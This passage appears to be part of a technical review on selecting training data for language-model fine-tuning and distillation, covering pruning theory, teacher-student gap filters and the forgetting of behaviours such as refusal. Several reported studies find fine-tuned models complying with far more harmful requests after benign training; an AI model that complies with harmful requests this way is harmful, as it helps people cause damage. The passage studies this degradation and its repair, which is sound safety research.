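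### Easy examples when data are scarce, hard ones when they are plentiful

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher and colleagues (2022) analysed mathematically which training examples a developer should keep. Their "teacher" is only a rule that supplies correct labels. It is a direction $T$ in $N$-dimensional space, and an input $x$ is labeled positive if $T \cdot x > 0$. The student tries to recover this direction from labeled examples. Its error rate is the angle between its direction and the teacher's, divided by 180°. An example's margin, $|T \cdot x|$, is its distance from the boundary, so hard examples have small margins. A developer does not know $T$, so they have to estimate the margins with a preliminary model.

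Suppose first that there are far fewer examples than dimensions. A reasonable student then simply averages the examples, after reversing the sign of the negative ones. Each example contributes its margin in the direction of $T$ and random noise in every other direction. If there are $\alpha$ kept examples per dimension, with an average margin of $\bar m$, the angle $\theta$ between student and teacher satisfies

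$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha}\,\bar m}{\sqrt{1 + \alpha \bar m^2}}.$$

A larger average margin therefore means a smaller error. If inputs follow a normal distribution and the developer has one example for every five dimensions but keeps only half, the results are:

| Half kept | Average margin | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0.32 | 46.7% |
| Random | 0.80 | 42.1% |
| Easiest | 1.27 | 37.8% |

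Guessing would give an error of 50%, so this student learns very little from the hard examples. They lie so close to the boundary that they give almost no information about its orientation.

A student that averages its examples would learn better from easy ones no matter how many it had. The student that Sorscher and colleagues studied instead places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. This is close to averaging when data are scarce, but when data are plentiful, the nearest examples alone determine the boundary.

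Suppose that student has an error of 1%. It is wrong only on inputs in the 1.8° wedge between its boundary and the correct one, so a random example has a 1 in 100 chance of exposing its mistake. That chance shrinks as the student improves, which is why doubling a large random dataset only halves the error. But almost all of the wedge lies within the tenth of inputs nearest the student's boundary, so choosing examples from that tenth raises the chance to about 1 in 10.

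A developer who prunes more aggressively as the dataset grows can keep this chance high. In theory, the error can then fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, instead of following the usual power law, but only if the score ranks examples accurately. Sorscher and colleagues found that pruning made the error fall faster than a power law in tests on CIFAR-10, images of house numbers, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

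The 10,000-prompt example includes both plentiful and scarce data. The pool has 4,000 dangerous requests, and the student already refuses 98% of them, so the theory favours keeping the difficult ones. Only 100 prompts are about restraint with tools, and the student fails half of them, so plain examples may teach it more than subtle ones. A gap filter applies the same rule to both groups. The comparison with classifiers is loose, because a pre-trained language model needs far fewer examples than a classifier trained from scratch, and nobody knows how many examples of a value count as plentiful.

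### Subtracting a reference model's loss

A high loss can mean that an example is useful or that nobody could learn from it. To separate the two, Mindermann and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, subtract the loss of a reference model trained on held-out data:

$$\text{reducible loss}(x, y) = \ell_{\text{student}}(x, y) - \ell_{\text{reference}}(x, y).$$

RHO-LOSS subtracts a reference model's loss on each example from the student's and favors examples where the difference is large. If the student's loss is 3.0 and the reference model's is 0.5, the difference is 2.5, and the example is well worth training on. If the losses are 3.0 and 2.9, the label is probably wrong or ambiguous, and RHO-LOSS will usually skip the example. It also skips an example on which the student's loss is already 0.1, because the student has nothing left to learn from it. The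 reference model can be smaller than the student and fairly inaccurate.

Of the methods in the pruning literature, RHO-LOSS is the most similar to the gap, since both compare the student with another model on the same input. However, the gap compares scores for two different responses, whereas RHO-LOSS compares two models' losses on the same label. The gap filter also drops the two kinds of example that RHO-LOSS skips, those the student has already mastered and those both models fail on.

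RHO-LOSS scores fresh candidates throughout training, so an example that the student has begun to forget regains a high score and can be selected the next time it is a candidate. A gap filter run once before training lacks this safeguard. Rescoring the full pool between rounds provides part of it, but the student may change a great deal within a round.

The gap filter is better suited than RHO-LOSS to rare situations. *No Train No Gain* (2023) explains that RHO-LOSS is designed to give less weight to outliers because they seldom appear in tests. A reference model trained on ordinary data will do badly on outliers, so its loss will differ little from that of the model being trained. But a developer may care most about an unusual situation, such as one in which an assistant has the means to blackmail someone. A good teacher's response would show a gap there, however rare the situation.

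The benefits of RHO-LOSS have not carried over well to language models. *No Train No Gain* tested it by pre-training two early language models, BERT and T5, and found that its advantage disappeared when compared with an ordinary run that had the same computing budget and a learning rate fully lowered by the end. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) adapted the same subtraction to reinforcement learning, using it to choose which past experiences an agent trains on again.

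### When random selection wins, and which groups lose

In *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), Ayed and Hayou argue that pruning by score is generally unsuitable when a developer keeps 30% of the data or less. In their experiments, performance dropped sharply at that level, and larger datasets did little to restore it. Sampling bias would explain this, since adding data doesn't correct a skewed selection. A random sample is less efficient at first, but this bias doesn't limit it as the dataset grows.

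They conclude that such pruning cannot beat the power law, which conflicts with the more hopeful finding of Sorscher and colleagues. The disagreement is partly about the quality of the scores. The theory predicts exponential improvement only with a very good score, and many scores that worked on small datasets did poorly on ImageNet.

The gap filter in the 10,000-prompt example kept 19%, well within the range where Ayed and Hayou would expect problems. Their threshold may not apply to fine-tuning, where the student has already learned most of what it needs, but it is still a reason to include a random selection of the same size in any test of a gap filter.

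Average accuracy also doesn't show which examples a model now gets wrong. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so an average loss of 0.2 points could be a loss of 2 points in one class and none in the others. On a test with the same mix of examples as the hypothetical pool, a student could lose all its restraint with tools while its overall score fell by at most one point.

Pruning tends to cause uneven losses of this kind because some classes contain more easy examples than others. On ImageNet, Sorscher and colleagues found that pruning by every score they tried made the classes less balanced, which reduced accuracy, so they guaranteed each class a minimum number of images. Values are harder to protect this way because prompts don't come labeled with the values they test.

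### Where a teacher's signal helps

Among the language-model experiments, the best support for the gap filter comes from Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*. They asked whether a teacher's token-by-token guidance moves a student towards correct answers. They had small Qwen models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters answer each question 200 times, then generated many more continuations from points where the attempts diverged. This gave them the chance $s_k$ that the student would reach a correct answer after choosing token $k$. If the student's probability for that token is $p_k$, the ideal adjustment to the token's score is proportional to

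$$p_k\,(s_k - \bar s), \qquad \bar s = \sum_j p_j s_j.$$

Suppose the student chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, which lead to a correct answer 20% and 70% of the time. Its average chance of success is 40%, so the ideal adjustments are −0.12 and +0.12. The researchers then calculated the adjustment that distillation would make and measured how well the two agreed, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for the opposite one. They averaged the results over eight forms of guidance, some from larger models and some from the student itself after it had seen a solution:

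| Student | Test | Agreement on correct attempts | Agreement on wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | BoolQ (reading) | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | BoolQ (reading) | 0.001 | 0.058 |
| 0.6 billion parameters | MMLU (knowledge) | 0.009 | 0.048 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | MMLU (knowledge) | 0.012 | 0.028 |

The guidance was more useful on wrong attempts than on correct ones in every row, although the difference in the last row could be due to chance. On correct attempts, the guidance was close to noise. This supports the idea behind the gap filter and fits Thinking Machines' observation that training a model on its own writing can make it slightly worse.

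However, all these averages are small. If every choice were between two tokens, an average of 0.058 would mean that the teacher pushed the right way about 53% of the time. Many disagreements were only about style, such as whether to write "4" or "four". The size of a disagreement was a poor guide to its usefulness, with correlations below 0.05. Armandpour and colleagues didn't train a student, so they measured the direction of a possible update, not its effect.

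Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, trained students only on attempts where the teacher's guidance was consistent with whether the attempt was correct. They kept a student's correct attempts at a problem if the teacher assigned the text at least as high a probability as the student did, and its wrong attempts if the teacher assigned no higher a probability than the student did. They discarded the rest. A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 45.9% on seven mathematics tests, against 40.7% with ordinary on-policy distillation. An 8-billion-parameter student averaged 49.4%, against 44.3%.

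The filter thus improved results by removing disagreements in which the teacher was probably wrong. Developers can identify these cases in mathematics because the problems have known answers, but for honesty or restraint they have only the judge. A judge that shares the teacher's faults would keep the kind of examples that Gan and colleagues removed.

### Random tokens against disputed ones

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Streaming On-Policy Distillation*, found that selecting for disagreement can do worse than choosing at random. They distilled a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model into one with 0.6 billion, starting from a partly trained student. In each small batch they trained on half of the available tokens, and they tested the student on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at three points in training:

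| Tokens kept | Mean accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random half | 71.55% | 71.80% |
| Half with the largest disagreement | 66.74% | 69.45% |
| Half with the largest disagreement, adjusted for overlap | 71.29% | 72.55% |

The adjusted rule multiplies the disagreement by the overlap between the two models' lists of most probable tokens. It favours places where the student's list is similar to the teacher's but the probabilities differ. Its results suggest that the largest disagreements caused the damage, perhaps because the student had generated text there that made the teacher's guidance hard to use.

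On a second mathematics test, the student trained on the most disputed tokens hit the length limit in 24.8% of its answers. Zhu and Wang suspect that it had trouble controlling length. Training only on disputed tokens gives a student little practice at ordinary ones, possibly including those that end an answer, but they did not test this explanation. Each rule had only one training run, so the exact differences are uncertain.

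Selecting by disagreement worked much better in Li and colleagues' experiment on prohibitions. Their two teachers were copies of one model, so they disagreed mostly about the rule that only one of them was given. Zhu and Wang compared two different models, which can disagree about anything. A gap filter also compares two different models, but a well-designed judge can ignore differences of style. The filter also keeps whole responses, so the student still trains on the ordinary tokens in them.

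### Examples beyond the student's ability

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that hard examples can be harmful even when their labels are right. They trained models on pairs of better and worse responses using direct preference optimization. To measure difficulty, they split the data in half, trained a model on one half and recorded its loss on the other, then repeated this with different splits. The hardest pairs were those on which a model still had a high loss after training on similar pairs. Different runs learned the pairs in much the same order, so difficulty was not specific to one run.

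The researchers then trained models on only the easiest half of a common preference dataset. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, a Mistral model trained this way had a win rate of 28.9%, compared with 12.5% when trained on all the pairs. For a Llama model, the figures were 25.3% and 15.5%. Training on the easier half also led to longer answers, which such tests tend to reward, but most of the improvement remained after correcting for length.

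Gao and colleagues tested several other explanations. Swapping the better and worse responses in the hardest 40% of pairs did not help, so wrong labels were probably not the main cause. Mixing random examples into every batch did not help either, which counts against forgetting as the cause. Changing the learning rate also did not help. The best share of the data to keep did rise with model size, from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs were beyond the smaller models' ability.

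A gap filter run before training cannot distinguish prompts the student will soon learn from and prompts it never will, because both show a gap. Repeated rounds of filtering and training increase the share of prompts it can't learn from. Suppose 1,000 prompts show a gap, the student can't learn from 200 of them, and each round of training closes half of the remaining gaps among the others. Those 200 prompts make up 20% of the first selection, 33% of the second, 50% of the third and 67% of the fourth. A developer can limit this by setting aside prompts whose gap has survived several rounds and reviewing them by hand.

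### Responses close to the student's own

A developer who has chosen the prompts can still choose among several good responses to each. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, introduce a method called GRAPE that picks the response the student already finds most probable. They collected solutions to about 80,800 coding, mathematics and logic problems from several models and filtered them for correct answers. They then compared GRAPE's choices with responses from the strongest model alone, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters:

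| Student | Strongest model's responses | GRAPE's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 38.8% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 18.9% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 42.9% | 56.7% |

The figures are averages over coding and mathematics tests. GRAPE keeps every prompt and chooses only the wording of the answer, so it can be combined with the gap filter even though it seeks out agreement. A developer could use the gap to find prompts where the student behaves badly, then train on whichever good response is closest to the student's own way of writing. This might also protect what the student already does well, since it would have less to change besides the behaviour in question, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure that.

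Training data can be too close to what the student would write itself. When Zhang and colleagues trained three of the students on solutions from an already trained version of the same model, all three did worse than with the original dataset. The Llama 3.1 student, for example, averaged 29.4%, compared with 36.8% with the original dataset.

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, help to reconcile the two ideas. They trained five students on mathematical reasoning from 11 teachers and measured how surprising each teacher's text was to the student, as the average negative log-probability per token. These are some of the results for a Qwen student with 7 billion parameters:

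| Teacher | Average surprise | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 47.6% |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 48.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.65 | 52.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 50.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 42.7% |

The student learned little from either the most familiar reasoning, which contained little that was new, or the least familiar, which was too different for it to learn from. The teacher's own ability did not explain the results either, since GPT-OSS-20B solved slightly more problems than Qwen-3-8B. Yang and colleagues found a better predictor by dividing the average rank of the teacher's tokens in the student's list of options by their average surprisal, a measure of how improbable they are under the student model. A low ratio means that the teacher's tokens are plausible options for the student but not ones it would usually pick. Across the five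 students, the ratio's rank correlation with accuracy after training averaged 0.86 in absolute value.

A model's values may follow a similar pattern. A student that sometimes admits its mistakes can already produce the behaviour and may need little training to do so more often, while one that never admits them may learn little from responses entirely unlike its own. No one has tested this, and a gap filter would treat the two students alike wherever both failed to admit a mistake.

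### A filter that removed every unsafe prompt

In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) discarded prompts with a large gap in quality between answers, though they compared answers from a single model. They had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answer each of 20,000 real user prompts 64 times, and scored the answers with a reward model. They reasoned that a vague or confused prompt produces answers of widely varying quality. They kept a prompt only if the gap between its best and worst scores was below the median, and if its worst answer was longer and scored higher than the median worst answer. This left 4,538 prompts.

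Training on preference pairs from those prompts gave a length-controlled win rate of 57.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 48.4% for training on all 20,000. The same rules also raised the win rate of a 70-billion-parameter model from 54.3% to 67.7%.

This filter and a gap filter would make opposite decisions about a prompt that the student answers inconsistently. If the student refuses a dangerous request in half of its attempts, its best and worst answers differ greatly, so Yu and colleagues would probably discard the prompt. A gap filter would keep the prompt, because a reliable teacher would outscore the student on average. Yu and colleagues assume that inconsistent answers are a sign of a bad prompt, which may often be true for ordinary chat. For values, the assumption behind a gap filter, that they are a sign of a weakness in the student, seems more plausible.

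Yu and colleagues' filter also removed every unsafe prompt, which they defined as one that GPT-4 or a large Llama model declined to answer at least once in three attempts. Unsafe prompts made up 12.27% of the original set, or about 2,450, and none of the 4,538 prompts that remained. Requiring the worst answer to be long reduced the share to 0.02%, and requiring it to score highly reduced the share to 0.04%, because refusals are short and the reward model gave them low scores. Limiting the gap alone reduced the share only to 8.07%.

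The researchers present this as a benefit, and it does stop the model from training on harmful answers, but it also removes every prompt that could have trained the model to refuse. They did not test the trained model's safety, and the general benchmarks on which it improved do not measure willingness to help with harmful requests.

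## What happens to behaviours the student already shares with the teacher

The student already shows the behaviours it shares with its teacher before fine-tuning starts. If disagreement-driven selection drops the prompts for one of them, training on the remaining prompts may leave that behaviour unchanged, strengthen it or weaken it. Researchers have measured this mostly for refusal of harmful requests, which even ordinary training data often weaken.

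### How training on one behaviour changes another

Each training step moves the student's weights $\theta$ a short way against $g_{\text{kept}}$, the gradient of the loss on the kept examples. Let $L_{\text{shared}}$ be the loss on a shared behaviour that the filter has dropped, and $g_{\text{shared}}$ its gradient. After one step with learning rate $\eta$, that loss is approximately

$$L_{\text{shared}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{kept}}) \approx L_{\text{shared}}(\theta) - \eta\; g_{\text{shared}} \cdot g_{\text{kept}}.$$

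If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the shared behaviour's loss falls, so the student improves at something it is not training on. If they are perpendicular, the loss stays the same. If they oppose each other, the loss rises. For example, in a model with two weights, gradients of $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ have a dot product of −2, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the shared behaviour's loss by 0.2.

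Admitting a mistake and admitting uncertainty probably require similar changes to the weights. Helping with a request that only sounds dangerous and refusing one that is dangerous probably require opposite changes, at least for the opening words of the response.

Because the filter drops the shared prompts, no step includes $g_{\text{shared}}$, which would otherwise push back harder as the student got worse.

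A student that has mastered a behaviour has little left to gain on it, so $g_{\text{shared}}$ is close to zero and the first-order change nearly vanishes. What remains is a smaller term that depends on $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the shared loss:

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\; g_{\text{kept}}^{\top} H\, g_{\text{kept}}.$$

At a minimum of the loss, this term cannot be negative. Unrelated training can therefore leave a fully mastered behaviour unchanged or damage it, but can hardly improve it. The damage is large only if the update is in a direction where the shared loss curves steeply.

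In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that safe responses are sensitive to weight changes in only a few directions. If 100 directions out of a billion were sensitive, a random update would have only about a ten-millionth of its squared length in them. But training updates are not random, and their direction changes as the weights move. Springer and colleagues prove that, if the curvature of the training loss bends the path towards the sensitive directions, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. With fourth-power growth, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. If the updates overlapped with the sensitive directions from the start, doubling it would multiply the damage by four.

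The proof assumes the bending, and the researchers could not measure its strength in a real model because doing so required too much computation. The proof explains how harmless training could break a behaviour that it initially seems not to affect, but not how often this happens.

### Refusal after harmless fine-tuning

Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on harmless data and gave them 520 harmful requests. A judge scored the responses from 1 (harmless) to 5. They trained either all the weights or only a small set of added ones, a cheaper method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation):

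| Training data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, all weights | Llama, LoRA | Llama, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 general instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

They call the degradation unavoidable, but refusal held in two of their results, both for Llama trained with LoRA. The same 100 mathematics problems that left Llama unchanged did more damage to Qwen than any other harmless dataset in the table. A developer therefore cannot tell from the data alone whether a shared behaviour will survive training.

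A much larger experiment shows which data are riskier on average. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. For seven of the models, they ran LoRA three times on each of five datasets:

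| Dataset | Content | Runs that weakened refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA | Medical questions | 0 of 21 |

The median rise in compliance with harmful requests was 22 points for Alpaca and Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca. All three failures on GSM8K involved OLMo 2. Training all the weights of two models on the instruction datasets raised compliance more, to between 41% and 84%. Three runs with the same model and data typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by 26, so a single training run is a poor test of whether a behaviour survives.

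Each LoRA run used 1,600 examples, close to the 1,890 that the gap filter kept from the hypothetical pool of 10,000 prompts. Most of those 1,890 were open-ended requests that the assistant should help with, so the selection is more like Alpaca than a mathematics dataset. It might be even riskier than Alpaca, because 61% of it is borderline requests that the student had handled badly, often by refusing. Training a model to answer harmless requests that it used to refuse can weaken its refusal of harmful ones, as Wang, Hu and colleagues found in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026).

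Choosing examples whose gradients do not oppose refusal does not reliably prevent the damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a Llama model first trained to refuse every harmful request in the test. The model gave unsafe responses to 83% of the requests after fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples, and to 54% after fine-tuning on the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. For a model with more refusal training, a second way of picking low-conflict examples did slightly worse than random choice. The first-order argument therefore explains part of the damage, but a small product between gradients at the start of training does not guarantee safety.

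The damage can also begin quickly, whereas a fourth-power law would imply a slow start. In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed step by step, the first eighth of training produced about two-fifths of the final rise in compliance. However, the law covers only the earliest steps, which may have ended before that point.

### What the student loses when it stops refusing

The fine-tuned models in these experiments still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart using a model's internal activations before fine-tuning, then applied the same probe to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, the separation had shrunk to a median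 of 38% of its original size in the models that refused less, compared with 87% in the others.

A probe can show that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Guo and colleagues tested whether it does by copying activations from the original model's final layer into the damaged model as the damaged model began its answer. This restored 97% of the original preference for refusing words over complying ones. The damage evidently lies mostly in the step from recognizing harm to refusing.

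Repairing such damage takes few examples. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten examples of safe behaviour brought the rate of unsafe responses back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. The hypothetical filtered dataset still contains 80 refusals, so it might protect refusal better than the experiments with Alpaca imply. But those 80 are mostly refusals of disguised requests, and Guo and colleagues did their repair after the other training, not during it. A developer also has to notice the damage before repairing it, which is easier for refusal, because it has standard tests, than for candour or restraint.

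Refusal seems more fragile than ability. When Guo and colleagues trained a Llama model on science questions and then on the same 100 Alpaca examples, its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, a much smaller change than in refusal. Experiments on how well mathematics or coding ability survives may therefore overestimate how well values survive.

### Changes after distillation

These fine-tuning datasets did not come from a teacher chosen for its values. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared ordinary chat models with models distilled from a stronger teacher that reasons step by step. The distillation aimed at reasoning, so nothing in it deliberately preserved other behaviour:

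| Measure | Chat models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity under neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped responses under neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.1% | 52.5% |
| Refusals to judge ordinary moral questions | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Private data leaked after examples of protecting it | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Private data leaked after examples of disclosing it | 96.5% | 49.7% |

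Toxicity hardly changed, stereotyping doubled and privacy improved, so the same kind of training can have different effects on different values. An average over the six rows would hide them.

The comparison cannot show whether a difference comes from the student losing old behaviour or acquiring the teacher's traits. The baseline is also not always the model from which the student was trained. For instance, DeepSeek built its smallest distilled model from a mathematical base model, but the baseline used here is a general chat model.

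Training on another model's text can also reduce a student's ability, even when the text is ordinary chat. The loss tends to appear on problems that need long reasoning, apparently because the student adopts a reasoning style it uses less well than its own. A little training on the student's own earlier responses usually restores most of the ability. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* that supervised training on a teacher's tokens may cause a student to lose abilities it already had.

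*Beyond the Teacher*, a study of on-policy distillation for models that act over many steps, traces one such loss to the training objective. A network computes a raw score, the logit $z_a$, for each token $a$ before turning the scores into probabilities. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student, the gradient with respect to that score is

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_S)}{\partial z_a} = p_S(a) - q(a).$$

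If the student gives a token a probability of 0.36 and the teacher gives it 0.05, training lowers the token's probability, whether or not the token leads to success. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) reports that actions that had worked for a Qwen student but that its teacher strongly disfavoured fell in average probability from 0.36 to 0.12 within five updates. Of 25 decisive actions in tasks that the student went on to lose, 22 halved in probability within the same five updates.

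When the student and teacher respond differently but equally well, training on the teacher's response pushes the student away from an approach that already works. The gap filter avoids this by dropping the prompt, so keeping every shared prompt with the teacher's wording is not obviously the safest choice.

### Training that skips mastered problems

To test the gap rule directly on values, researchers could train one student on gap-filtered alignment data and another on the full pool, then measure the values that both students shared with the teacher before training. No such test has been published. The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics, where many training methods skip problems the model has already mastered.

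In this kind of training, the model attempts each problem several times and an automatic check scores the answers. The update compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem. If every attempt is correct, every score equals the average, so the problem contributes nothing to the update, much like a prompt without a gap.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a series of reasoning models, reports that the developers filtered out problems the model had solved every time or never after each pass through the data. They gave each of the problems it had always solved a 1% chance of returning, because the model might forget how to solve it. The same rate would return about 39 of the 3,920 refusals that the gap filter dropped.

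The worry about forgetting is justified, since *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) documents problems that a model masters and then gets wrong later in the same training run. The paper measures mastery by the share of attempts that succeed, so it can detect a partial decline, such as a drop from 16 correct attempts out of 16 to 12 out of 16. A judge who looked at one response per prompt would usually miss this decline. As a remedy, the paper proposes revisiting mastered problems as training continues.

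Training on hard problems for a long time can make a model forget easy ones. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters trained on hard mathematics problems and became able to solve more of them when given many attempts. With prolonged training, though, its accuracy on the first attempt fell because it was forgetting easy problems. By contrast, Toneva and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on hard examples mostly retained the easy ones. The difference may be due to the length of training or to the tasks, since classifying an image has little in common with writing out a solution.

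*The Invisible Leash* (2025) tracks a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a method that skips problems the model always or never solves. Given many attempts, the trained model could still solve most of the test problems that the original could. But on five of six test sets, it had lost more problems than it had gained by step 300. On a set of olympiad problems, it had gained 13 and lost 22 by step 30, and gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. No matching run kept the mastered problems, so skipping them may not be the cause of the losses.

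### What predicts survival

Some shared behaviours survive because new training keeps using them. In *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a student learned a subject from its teacher in stages, and the researchers kept testing it on topics it had already mastered. Its scores on those topics relative to the teacher's stayed level or rose slightly. The researchers credit the order of the topics, since each one built on earlier ones and so kept the student practising them. Training on a response about restraint with tools may likewise give the student practice in honesty, but training on one that helps with a borderline request gives it no practice in refusing.

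How far the student moves from its original model also predicts how much it forgets. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at similar performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. How much a model forgot depended on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task. A developer can therefore calculate this divergence from the kept prompts without knowing which other behaviours are at risk.

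Divergence is not a precise enough measure to show which behaviour will suffer. On toxicity prompts, Kini and colleagues measured similar divergences for a distilled model (357) and one trained by reinforcement learning (346). Yet toxicity rose by only about 3 points on average for distilled models and by 14 for those trained by reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does because it trains on the model's own recent responses. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the reduced forgetting to this on-policy data rather than to other features of the algorithms. Supervised fine-tuning could achieve much of the same benefit if the model generated new training responses at every epoch, but not if it generated them only once, before training. A developer using a gap filter could therefore let the student try each kept prompt again between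 epochs, then train it on its own response if the judge rates that response as highly as the teacher's, and on the teacher's otherwise.

Restricting the update, for example with LoRA, helps less reliably. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning all the weights of a standard Llama chat model on Alpaca raised its unsafe responses from 6% to 75% with 100 examples and to 71% with 5,000. With LoRA, the figures were 2% and 45%, so most of the protection was gone with 5,000 examples. Cao and colleagues also used LoRA in their Alpaca runs, and refusal weakened in every one.

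*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) finds that forgetting also depends on learning rate and spare capacity. A lower learning rate reduces forgetting but requires more steps to learn the new material. A very small model trained on an enormous amount of text could not learn more Spanish without getting worse at English, while larger models with less prior training had the capacity for both. A small student that has already had very long pre-training may therefore be a poor candidate for training on gaps alone.

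### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes examples of what the model could already do into the new training data. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) measured how little replay may be necessary. One Qwen model with 9 billion parameters was trained on 579 of its own correct mathematics solutions, about eight times each, and a comparison model was trained on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of test problems. After 60 updates on everyday instructions, the model trained on repeated solutions had lost 13.1 points more than the comparison model.

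Sheikh then replaced 6.25% of each batch, or two examples in 32, with the model's own training texts. The extra loss fell to 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. At three times the learning rate, accuracy was 91.5% with this replay and 59.3% without it. On puzzles whose training answers contained no reasoning, accuracy was 55.8% with replay and 22.5% without it, so replay did not fully protect the model against harsher training.

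The experiment concerns reasoning, and its results may not carry over to values, but they suggest that repeating a small replay set can do damage. A third model saw the same 579 problems just as often, but with a new solution each time, and lost nothing, so the damage came from repeating the same texts. A developer who samples 196 agreed refusals should probably draw a new sample for each epoch instead of repeating the first one. The pool of 3,920 is enough for 20 samples without repetition.

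When old training data is unavailable, a language model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn, including addition and sorting digits. With ordinary training, it lost the ability to do each task as it learned the next. When it also trained on examples it had generated before starting each new task, it could still do all four.

### A penalty for moving away

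Marek and colleagues obtained their best results with a penalty on changes in the model's probabilities. If $p_0$ is the student before training and $p_S$ the student now, the loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{kept}} + \lambda\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x))\big],$$

where the average covers the replayed text and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. At the start, the two models are identical and the penalty exerts no force. It begins to pull the student back only when its predictions change. Ordinary training on the student's own samples has the same effect on average, but each sampled token adds noise. This fits Thinking Machines' explanation of why a model got worse when it trained on its own writing.

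The researchers tested the penalty by teaching a 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on tests of science and general knowledge, and the penalty prevented almost all of that loss. The penalty worked equally well on text the model had generated and on another developer's pre-training data. Ordinary next-token training on that outside data made forgetting worse, probably because the model also had to learn unfamiliar text.

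Their way of generating replay text would need to change to suit values. They gave the model only a marker that opens a text, and it produced text such as the title of a medical trial, the story of Cinderella and some Python code. Such text would seldom show an assistant refusing a request or admitting a mistake. The choice of prompts matters because Springer and colleagues show that, for a model that starts out behaving ideally, the loss of a behaviour equals the divergence on that behaviour's own prompts. A penalty that covered only the prompts where student and teacher disagreed would leave the student free to change on the prompts the filter had dropped.

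### Replay when the loss rises

A fixed share of replay spends as much training on stable behaviours as on fragile ones. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let old and new examples compete for places in each batch. For an old example, the score is the rise in loss since training began:

$$\ell_{\text{current}}(x) - \ell_{\text{start}}(x).$$

The method scores each new example with RHO-LOSS, using a model already trained on the new material as the reference. At the start, every old example scores zero and the batch is nearly all new examples. As the model forgets, the old examples it is forgetting rise in the ranking and return to the batch.

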